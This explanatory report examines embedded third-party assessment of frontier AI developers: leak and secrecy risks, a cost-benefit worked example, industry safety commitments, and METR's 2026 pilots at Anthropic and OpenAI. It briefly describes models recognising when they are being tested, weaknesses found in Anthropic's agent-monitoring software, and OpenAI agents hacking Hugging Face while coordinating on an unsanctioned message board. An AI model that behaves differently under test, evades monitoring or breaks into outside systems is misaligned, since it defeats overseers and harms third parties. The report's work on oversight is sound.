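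There is little evidence from real cases. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This is the RUSI report's closest example to a leak through assessment, and it happened because Meta had shared the model itself without adequate restrictions. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen digital tokens used by Drift, a chatbot made by Salesloft, and used them to take large volumes of customer data from Salesforce accounts. No AI assessor was involved, but attackers could exploit an assessor's login in the same way. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents, so the small number of known cases may reflect either a low risk or underreporting.

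Most of the remedies are ordinary computer security measures. Companies can require hardware security keys, make logins expire automatically, screen the assessor's staff and oblige the assessor to report any breach. They can also keep the weights in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer from which users cannot copy anything. This should prevent a repeat of the LLaMA leak, but a small non-profit may struggle to afford the security required. In May 2026 there was also still no shared international standard for access, so each company and assessor had to agree on their own rules.

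### Why working on site changes the risks

On-site assessment carries less risk of some kinds of theft than remote assessment does. A remote assessor needs credentials that work over the internet. Stolen credentials are one of the most common ways into an organisation, according to the security reports that Charnock and colleagues cite, and leaked keys can keep working for months. If the assessor instead sits in a locked room and uses the company's computer, the company need not issue such credentials. The European Central Bank's inspectors work much like this. The bank under inspection gives them a lockable office and read-only access to the relevant systems.

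But an assessor working on site sees and hears far more than a remote tester would. Moving the work on site therefore lowers the risk that an outside attacker will steal the model but raises the risk that the assessor will learn the company's methods. For society this is probably a good trade. A stolen model could help criminals anywhere, while a leaked training method mostly helps a competitor and loses value as the field advances. A company might disagree, because losing its lead to a competitor may be what it fears most.

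### Keeping the test secret from the company

Assessors also have information to protect. If a developer sees the test questions, those questions may end up in its next model's training data, and a high score would then show only that the model had seen the answers. Questions about weapons or hacking can also be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues call the result a mutual privacy problem and define it with four sets. P(D) is what the developer wants to hide, and R(D) is what it needs to learn from the assessor. P(A) and R(A) are the equivalent sets for the assessor. The problem exists if P(D) overlaps with R(A) and P(A) overlaps with R(D), so that each side needs something the other wants to hide.

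The developer wants to be sure that the assessor is staying within the agreed limits and isn't trying to copy the model, and the simplest way to check is to watch. Hurel and colleagues recommend keeping session logs and reviewing the assessor's queries. This protects the developer's secrets, but it also reveals the assessor's confidential questions, even though the developer may have no interest in them. When OpenAI's o3 model took the ARC-AGI reasoning test, the test's creators used only a "semi-private" set of puzzles and withheld the fully private set because they could not rule out a leak through OpenAI's systems.

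Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in some Volkswagen cars detected official tests from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and adjusted the emission controls accordingly. Volkswagen could do this because it knew the test procedure in detail. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, since it generally knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

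They discuss three ways out:

- A neutral intermediary could watch both sides and tell each only what it needs to know. The developer would have to give up some control, and everyone would have to trust the intermediary.
- Cryptography could in principle prove that a test followed the rules without revealing its contents. So far, researchers have used it to protect the model, and Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on guaranteeing that a developer isn't logging an assessor's questions.
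- Secure enclaves could hide the model from the assessor and the questions from the developer. A working demonstration exists, but it handled only a simple benchmark and still revealed the model's architecture to the assessor.

Not everyone would want assessors to keep their methods completely secret from developers. After an early assessment by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the assessors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but would rather give assessors more access and information than show developers the test. Some duplicated work seems acceptable in exchange for keeping the test hidden.

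### Staff time and scarce assessors

An assessment takes up the time of engineers, lawyers, security staff and managers, who are often also preparing the release. If testing takes 20 business days, the model may change so much in that time that the company launches a different version from the one the assessor examined.

Charnock and colleagues expect the burden on a company to be manageable, though they don't estimate the staff hours. Much of the work resembles taking on a new employee, and standard contracts and a dedicated liaison would reduce it. A company can also reuse the findings, for example in the summaries of risk from internal AI use that California requires every three months or on another reasonable schedule. For a developer with billions of dollars in revenue, staff time alone seems unlikely to outweigh the benefits of assessment.

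The shortage of assessors is harder to solve. Few organisations can do this work, and an assessor who spends three months inside one company can't test another company's new model during that time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR already measures some public models late and may skip others because its capacity is limited. A deep assessment therefore displaces other assessments, and the budget of the company that asked for it doesn't include that loss. Charnock and colleagues hope that growing demand will bring more people into the field. It probably will, but training them takes time, and developers also want to hire the most likely recruits.

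AI doesn't seem able to fill the gap yet. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful.

### Embarrassment and lawsuits

A company that invites outside assessors may not like what they find. Suppose it has told the public that its monitoring catches misbehaving AI agents, and the assessors discover one that the monitoring missed. Publishing the finding would hurt the company's reputation, and the company might also have to defend its earlier statement in court.

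The findings can reach a court even if nobody publishes them. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a security consultant prepared a forensic report, and a federal court later ordered the bank to hand it over. Charnock and colleagues use the case to show that confidential findings may not stay confidential. An assessor's notes could likewise become evidence against the company, and some findings might trigger a legal duty to report. A company that had never allowed an assessment would have no such notes to hand over. (If assessment stays voluntary, this also puts willing companies at a disadvantage.)

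The proposed protections are partial. A contract can oblige the assessor to warn the company about any demand for documents, where the law allows, and to ask the court for confidential treatment, but it cannot stop the court from ordering disclosure. The company can check the draft for factual errors and publish a reply. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. These would reassure developers but remove much of the benefit to everyone else, because developers would be most likely to withdraw from assessments that had found problems.

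Charnock and colleagues concede that developers will largely have to accept these risks, since an assessment that could never embarrass anyone would be worthless as assurance. When an accurate report drives customers away from a careless company, the company loses business, but its customers learn something they needed to know. Most of the company's loss therefore shouldn't count as a cost to society, although the company will count all of it.

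### Has anyone measured the balance?

No one has published a figure for the benefits. Charnock and colleagues judge that they substantially outweigh the risks, citing two short pilots, several recent incidents that better scrutiny might have prevented, and comparisons with industries such as banking and nuclear power. This is reasonable evidence that embedded assessments can be done and can find real faults. It doesn't show how many incidents they prevent, or how often they would leak secrets if every developer hosted them.

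In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues argued more indirectly that the benefits of wider access "might" outweigh the costs, because companies often volunteer for assessments that no law requires. They were right to be cautious. A company that agrees to a week of testing through an API presumably expects to gain from it, but that doesn't tell us whether it would gain from giving assessors months of access to its internal systems. Companies that refused may also have had good reasons. And a company's choice reflects only its own gains and losses, which can differ greatly from everyone else's.

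The benefits of outside assessment could be measured better. A developer could plant faults in its monitoring and compare how many the assessor finds with how many its own staff find. Researchers could also compare incidents over several years at companies with and without deep assessments, although the comparison would be rough because there are so few frontier developers.

### A worked example

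An assessment can be worth its cost to society as a whole but not to the company that pays for it. Suppose one costs the company $2 million, including staff time, and cuts the chance of a serious incident by one percentage point. The incident would cost the company $100 million and other people $400 million.

The company saves 1% of $100 million on average, or $1 million, but spends $2 million on the assessment, so it loses $1 million. Society as a whole, including the company, saves 1% of $500 million, or $5 million, and gains $3 million after subtracting the cost of the assessment. If the company considers only its own money, it will turn down an assessment that would benefit society as a whole.

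The result depends heavily on how much the assessment reduces the risk, which is also the number that nobody knows. With the other invented figures unchanged:

| Fall in the chance of an incident | Company's net result | Society's net result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percentage points | –$1.8 million | –$1 million |
| 0.4 points | –$1.6 million | $0 |
| 1 point | –$1 million | +$3 million |
| 2 points | $0 | +$8 million |
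| 3 points | +$1 million | +$13 million |

Anywhere between 0.4 and 2 points, the assessment is worth having and the company loses money on it.

In the original example, a better reputation could change the company's mind if it were worth more than $1 million. If a favourable report raises the company's chance of winning a contract by ten percentage points, and the contract would bring in $15 million of profit, the report is worth $1.5 million on average and the company ends up $0.5 million ahead. But a 10% chance of an unfavourable finding that costs the company $8 million in lost business would reduce that by $0.8 million, leaving a loss of $0.3 million. In either case, the result for society hardly changes if the business only moves between the company and its rivals.

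Liability could have a similar effect. If the company expected to compensate other people for more than a quarter of their $400 million loss, the assessment would pay for itself without any gain in reputation.

The risk of leaks counts against assessment. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing secrets worth $500 million would add $0.5 million to the company's expected costs. For society, theft of the model's weights is the greater concern. If the assessment created a one-in-a-thousand chance that criminals would steal them and do $3 billion of damage, the expected loss alone would cancel society's $3 million gain. The case for deep access therefore depends on good security, however much the assessor might find.

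### How much can an assessment find?

The one-point reduction in risk could arise, for instance, if there were a 5% chance that a hidden fault would cause an incident, a 40% chance that the assessor would find the fault, and a 50% chance that the company would then fix it in time (0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.01). These figures are also invented, but they illustrate how much the benefit depends on the assessor's chance of finding the fault. If that chance fell from 40% to 10%, the risk would fall by only a quarter of a point, and society would lose $0.75 million on the assessment.

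Assessments may be unlikely to find some faults. A clean result may mean only that the test failed to bring out the danger. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading safety evaluations like any other scientific experiment and asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Developers face the same problem with their own tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. A clean result could also do harm if it led the company to relax its safeguards.

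A model may also recognise that it is being tested, as GPT-5.5 often seemed to do when Apollo Research examined it. The Volkswagen engineers had to write software to detect tests, whereas a language model may infer that it is in one from clues in the prompt, without anyone intending it to. Assessors with access to internal records can partly address this by studying what a model did during real work as well as in staged tests.

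Capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. For example, METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model could already do nearly all the tasks in the set. The estimate therefore depended mostly on the few very long tasks that remained, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a human instead of timing one.

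METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. That should help for a while, but longer tasks are expensive to build and time, and open-ended ones often have no answer that a computer can check. A human expert then has to judge the result, so the shortage of assessors becomes a problem again. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI evaluation lacked a rigorous science. More than a year later, Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, still found many questions about the state of the science and the independence of the field.

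These problems weaken some assessments more than others. Assessors would find it very hard to establish that a model would never help with a weapon or deceive its users, but they can much more easily find out whether a company's monitoring covers all its AI agents, whether staff follow up the alarms, or whether an agent can get round its restrictions. Assessors can check these things directly and the company can fix the faults they find, so the claim that the benefits outweigh the costs is most plausible for these checks. However, the checks also require deep access, which brings the risks to secrecy that make companies hesitate.

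## What have AI companies promised, and have they kept their promises?

Since 2023, frontier AI developers have promised outside testing of their models, and their promises have become more specific. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have let outsiders test many of their important models, although some tests were rushed and some reports came late. Clear breaches of the promises are uncommon, partly because many are worded so loosely that a company could hardly break them.

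### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", meaning that people inside and outside the company would attack a model to find its dangers. They also promised to publish reports on significant new models, including the results of safety evaluations. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

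These commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the best available in July 2023, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They didn't specify how long the outside testers would have, how much they would see, or what would happen if they found something alarming, so a weekend of testing by one consultant would arguably have met the commitments.

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Elon Musk's xAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed a second set of commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Seoul text was weaker on outside testing than the 2023 one. Companies were to consider results from "internal and external evaluations as appropriate" and explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in assessing risks, so a company could comply by disclosing that none had.

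### What the companies' own frameworks require

Each company writes its own safety framework, so it also decides how firmly to commit to outside testing. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for third parties to evaluate a model's dangerous abilities if OpenAI decides that the release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". OpenAI makes both judgements, so it would be very hard to show that it had broken this promise, even if no outsider tested its models for years. The EU's code has a similar exception, but requires reasonable efforts to find an evaluator.

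Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, promised only to explore how to involve independent third parties. Anthropic's October 2024 policy went further, committing the company to consult outside experts on its tests and to commission a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. Outsiders can check whether such a review takes place.

A company can change or drop even a firm promise by revising its framework, and all three companies have revised theirs. Under OpenAI's 2025 version, the company may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must acknowledge the change publicly.

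### Anthropic's pledge of September 2026

Anthropic's chief executive made the most demanding promise so far on 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. His plan begins with every frontier developer giving "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". These evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess both how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial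 control.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the plan. Karpf is more sceptical, because Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. These are fair reasons to be suspicious of a general slowdown, which could protect whoever is ahead. They are weaker reasons to doubt the promise of access, since Anthropic itself bears the cost and the possible embarrassment.

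A stronger objection is that Anthropic can withdraw the access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. The "ongoing" arrangement therefore lasts only as long as Anthropic wants, though ending it without an explanation would be awkward after such a public pledge.

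### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, six companies jointly promised to accept outside scrutiny. Their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

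The accord followed the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four at Anthropic by then and notes that Meta had also disclosed a testing incident. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

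The text fills a single page, with the signatures on another. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of it. Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. These cover areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and the company must also ensure that its models do not hack into systems.
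2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company deals with the problems they identify.

This is firmer than the earlier group promises because it omits the qualifier "as appropriate" and gives the auditor a route to the board. But the auditor only assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If the company chose to monitor only a tenth of its AI agents' actions, and did so reliably, an auditor could correctly report that the monitoring worked. The Illinois audit has the same weakness. The four layers also don't specify how much access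 the auditor gets or how often it must assess the company, and they don't require anyone to publish the results.

A company that ignores the accord faces no legal penalty. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The signatories agreed only that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Reactions differed mainly over whether this was enough. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as deliberately light-touch and contrasts Amodei, who called it only "a start", with Trump's adviser David Sacks, who treated the job as done. At the Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as "in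 many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Amodei (2026) has since asked for more than self-regulation, and in November proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

The companies do have reasons to keep their word. The president signed the accord, and his administration had already shown in June that it could force a company to withdraw its best models. The government also set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that the task force had told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But this pressure depends on the attitude of one administration, and nobody can predict what would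 trigger it.

### The deadline for hiring auditors

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies agreed on some with the task force. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, by 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it plans to introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance.

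The new dates didn't make the promises enforceable. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that still calls the accord "nonbinding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Oddly, a company may also hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit. The hiring deadline is still an improvement, because in January anyone will be able to ask each company to name its auditor, and a company without one will have broken a promise.

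### How researchers have scored the companies

The most direct attempt to measure compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang et al., 2025), which covers the 2023 commitments. It turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only 53%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

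A company that scores zero here may still protect its weights, because the method gives no credit for anything a company does in private, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. The scores therefore measure how well outsiders can confirm that companies kept their promises, and companies probably kept more of them than outsiders can confirm. For governance, however, a promise that nobody can check is little more useful than a broken one. The study recommends that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

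The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index includes companies that never made the White House commitments, which the other study had to leave out. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu (by then called Z.ai) each got a D, and Alibaba a D–. But the panel also marked companies down for lacking things they never promised, such as a credible plan for controlling AI far more capable than humans, so a low grade is not evidence of a broken promise. The institute campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and a different organisation might have chosen different indicators.

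### Promises too vague to break

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. It told the news site TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. The 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than the leading models of that time, and OpenAI was largely free to decide which of its releases counted as significant. Critics would therefore have struggled to prove that the omission broke a commitment.

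In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as bioterrorism. Meta was not among the three, although it had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments and had released its Llama 4 models that April. Meta can still argue that it kept its promises, because its documentation did describe red-teaming and neither set of commitments specifies how much testing is enough.

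Counting broken promises is a poor way to judge which company is safer, because a company can avoid breaking promises by making none. DeepSeek signed neither set of commitments, and METR examined its models only after their public release. A ranking by broken promises would still put DeepSeek ahead of companies that had arranged far more outside testing.

### Promises broken

The clearest breach is by xAI. It had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but that month it released only a draft, which applied to unspecified future models. It said a revised version would follow within three months, then missed that deadline too. Both failures are easy to identify because the promises had dates. In July it launched Grok 4, which it presented as the most intelligent model in the world, without a safety report. It published the finished framework and a short report on Grok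 4 in August, when the model had been on sale for about six weeks.

Google's case is more disputed. On 25 March 2025 it gave the public access to a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that it described as experimental, and it published a brief model card three weeks later. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) dates the detailed report to 27 June, three months after the release. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. Neither the White House nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for such reports, so Google can argue that it has kept to the wording. But people were using the model for weeks before they could read anything about its safety tests, and the promise was presumably meant to inform them.

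### Promises kept late or in a weaker form

More often, companies do roughly what they promised, but later or less thoroughly than expected. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading companies backed a plan for governments to test new models before release. Politico reported the following April that only Google DeepMind had given the UK AI Safety Institute anything close to early access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". By the end of 2024, however, the UK institute and its US counterpart had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

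Outside testers have also had less time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had allowed six months for testing GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, but was giving some testers of o3 less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation may make standard tests more efficient, but it helps less with abilities that nobody has thought to test for. METR also noted that it had examined o3 in a relatively short time. OpenAI had still kept its promise of external red-teaming, which didn't include a minimum duration.

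The published reports also often lack detail. Reed and colleagues compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist of what readers need to know about tests for chemical and biological dangers. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, then settled their differences with a third and invited the companies to object. For its best-scoring test, the o3 report fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports stated concretely what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong. The companies wrote these reports before the checklist existed, so they broke no rule by falling short of it. The three reports were among the most detailed available, and some other companies had published none for their flagship models.

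OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of practical virology, which suggested that o3 was no better. The company had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so there is no sign of bad faith. But anyone who relied on OpenAI's report would have missed an increase in a dangerous ability.

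Anthropic moved fairly quickly on its September pledge. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access, was working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. But Anthropic also heavily redacted METR's report on its research. The company had warned in October that it couldn't share everything publicly, and it can argue that withholding confidential evidence is not editorial control. Still, most people who read in September that evaluators could publish freely probably expected to see more of the evidence.

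## What happened when companies let assessors inside in 2026?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI became the first frontier AI developers to let outside assessors examine their internal systems from inside the company. METR started with one person at Anthropic for three weeks in March and had six there by mid-October. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The assessors learned things that testing a model over the internet would probably not have revealed. But both companies kept some control over what evidence the public could see, and OpenAI's first agreements give less access than its chief executive had promised.

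### Two pilots

In the March pilot, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the software that Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues report that METR considered one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote tester would probably have missed it.

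The public learned little from this. METR wrote a 26-page report and gave Anthropic the full text, but let only some of its own staff read a redacted version. Everyone else got a short post in which METR said that some of the weaknesses now had fixes, and that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Publishing a list of weaknesses in a working security system would have been unwise, but without one, readers can't judge how serious they were.

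The second pilot came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August to investigate.

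According to Charnock and colleagues, the team couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The team's three members also had far too much material to analyse themselves, so they gave a substantial part of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Being on site helped them ask how OpenAI had put together the data they were analysing, and request a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved limited.

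OpenAI published a technical report on the incident at about the same time, which allows a rare comparison between a company's account and an outsider's. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reviewed both. He found one key new fact and some good practical steps in OpenAI's report, but few answers to his main questions and little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture. His post on the outside investigation, Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), treats METR's findings as far more revealing and more alarming. This is one reader's opinion, and the two reports had partly different aims, since METR concentrated on how the agents behaved and reasoned. Still, three people were able to add this much in six days, which is a good sign for outside investigation.

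### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before, on weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report of August. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It allowed publication without redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

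The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October removed the veto. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes six METR staff as having access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also supplied computers and office space (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can still require redactions, but only in predefined categories of sensitive information.

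Using company computers is a sensible precaution. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but the incidents still give companies reason to keep their secrets on their own machines.

Anthropic explains the arrangement as a substitute for publishing everything. Some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, so the evaluators see it and then share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with the public. Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise in how tests can go wrong, hold no equity in the company, and don't depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes, citing TechCrunch, reported that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests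 matter as well as access. Repeating METR's tests would be especially hard because a second assessor would need Anthropic's permission to come in.

### How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR published its first large study from inside Anthropic on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research and development. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build better models may improve them faster than anyone can work out how to control them.

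According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. As usual, METR took no payment beyond free tokens, which it mostly used for data analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the data covered unreleased as well as released models and that METR also reviewed employee surveys. However, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

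The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen from March 2024 to October 2025. It then formed an overall judgement from this comparison and its other evidence.

| Estimate | Current rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
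|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how METR analysed the data. A rate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR suggests two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

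METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. For example, if the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20, AI would account for about 8 of the extra 10 points. METR calls this estimate substantially uncertain, and thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It is more confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

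Some of these qualifications did not reach the public. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, mostly with clear answers, and METR is unsure how closely progress on them tracks ability in messier real work. The benchmarks are also becoming less informative as the models approach the maximum scores.

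### What readers can check

To avoid helping its competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence central to METR's conclusions, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

A reader can still follow METR's method, see how much the answer changes with different assumptions, and make a rough comparison with public benchmark scores for Anthropic's released models. But outsiders can't check the internal measures or redo the reasoning behind the 80%. Publishing everything might not have settled the question. METR explains that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to combine it. This makes the redactions a bigger problem,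 because other experts can help interpret ambiguous evidence.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A competitor could learn from estimates of algorithmic progress which lines of research pay off, and a company that says AI development is going too fast has some reason not to speed up its rivals. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR perhaps could, but it would have trouble explaining its judgment without describing the secrets.

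The scope of the work also shrank. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, but the public still has no outside confirmation of how much computing power it uses for safety. METR was able to disclose the change. It also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

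The November report only partly tests the new arrangement. Most of the eleven weeks had passed before Anthropic announced employee-like access on 15 October, and METR describes a right to redact any non-public information from this report. The predefined categories will have to be narrower than that to protect readers.

### Comparing the public report with the private one

METR's most useful finding may be in a shorter document from the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined what Anthropic had told the public in August. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

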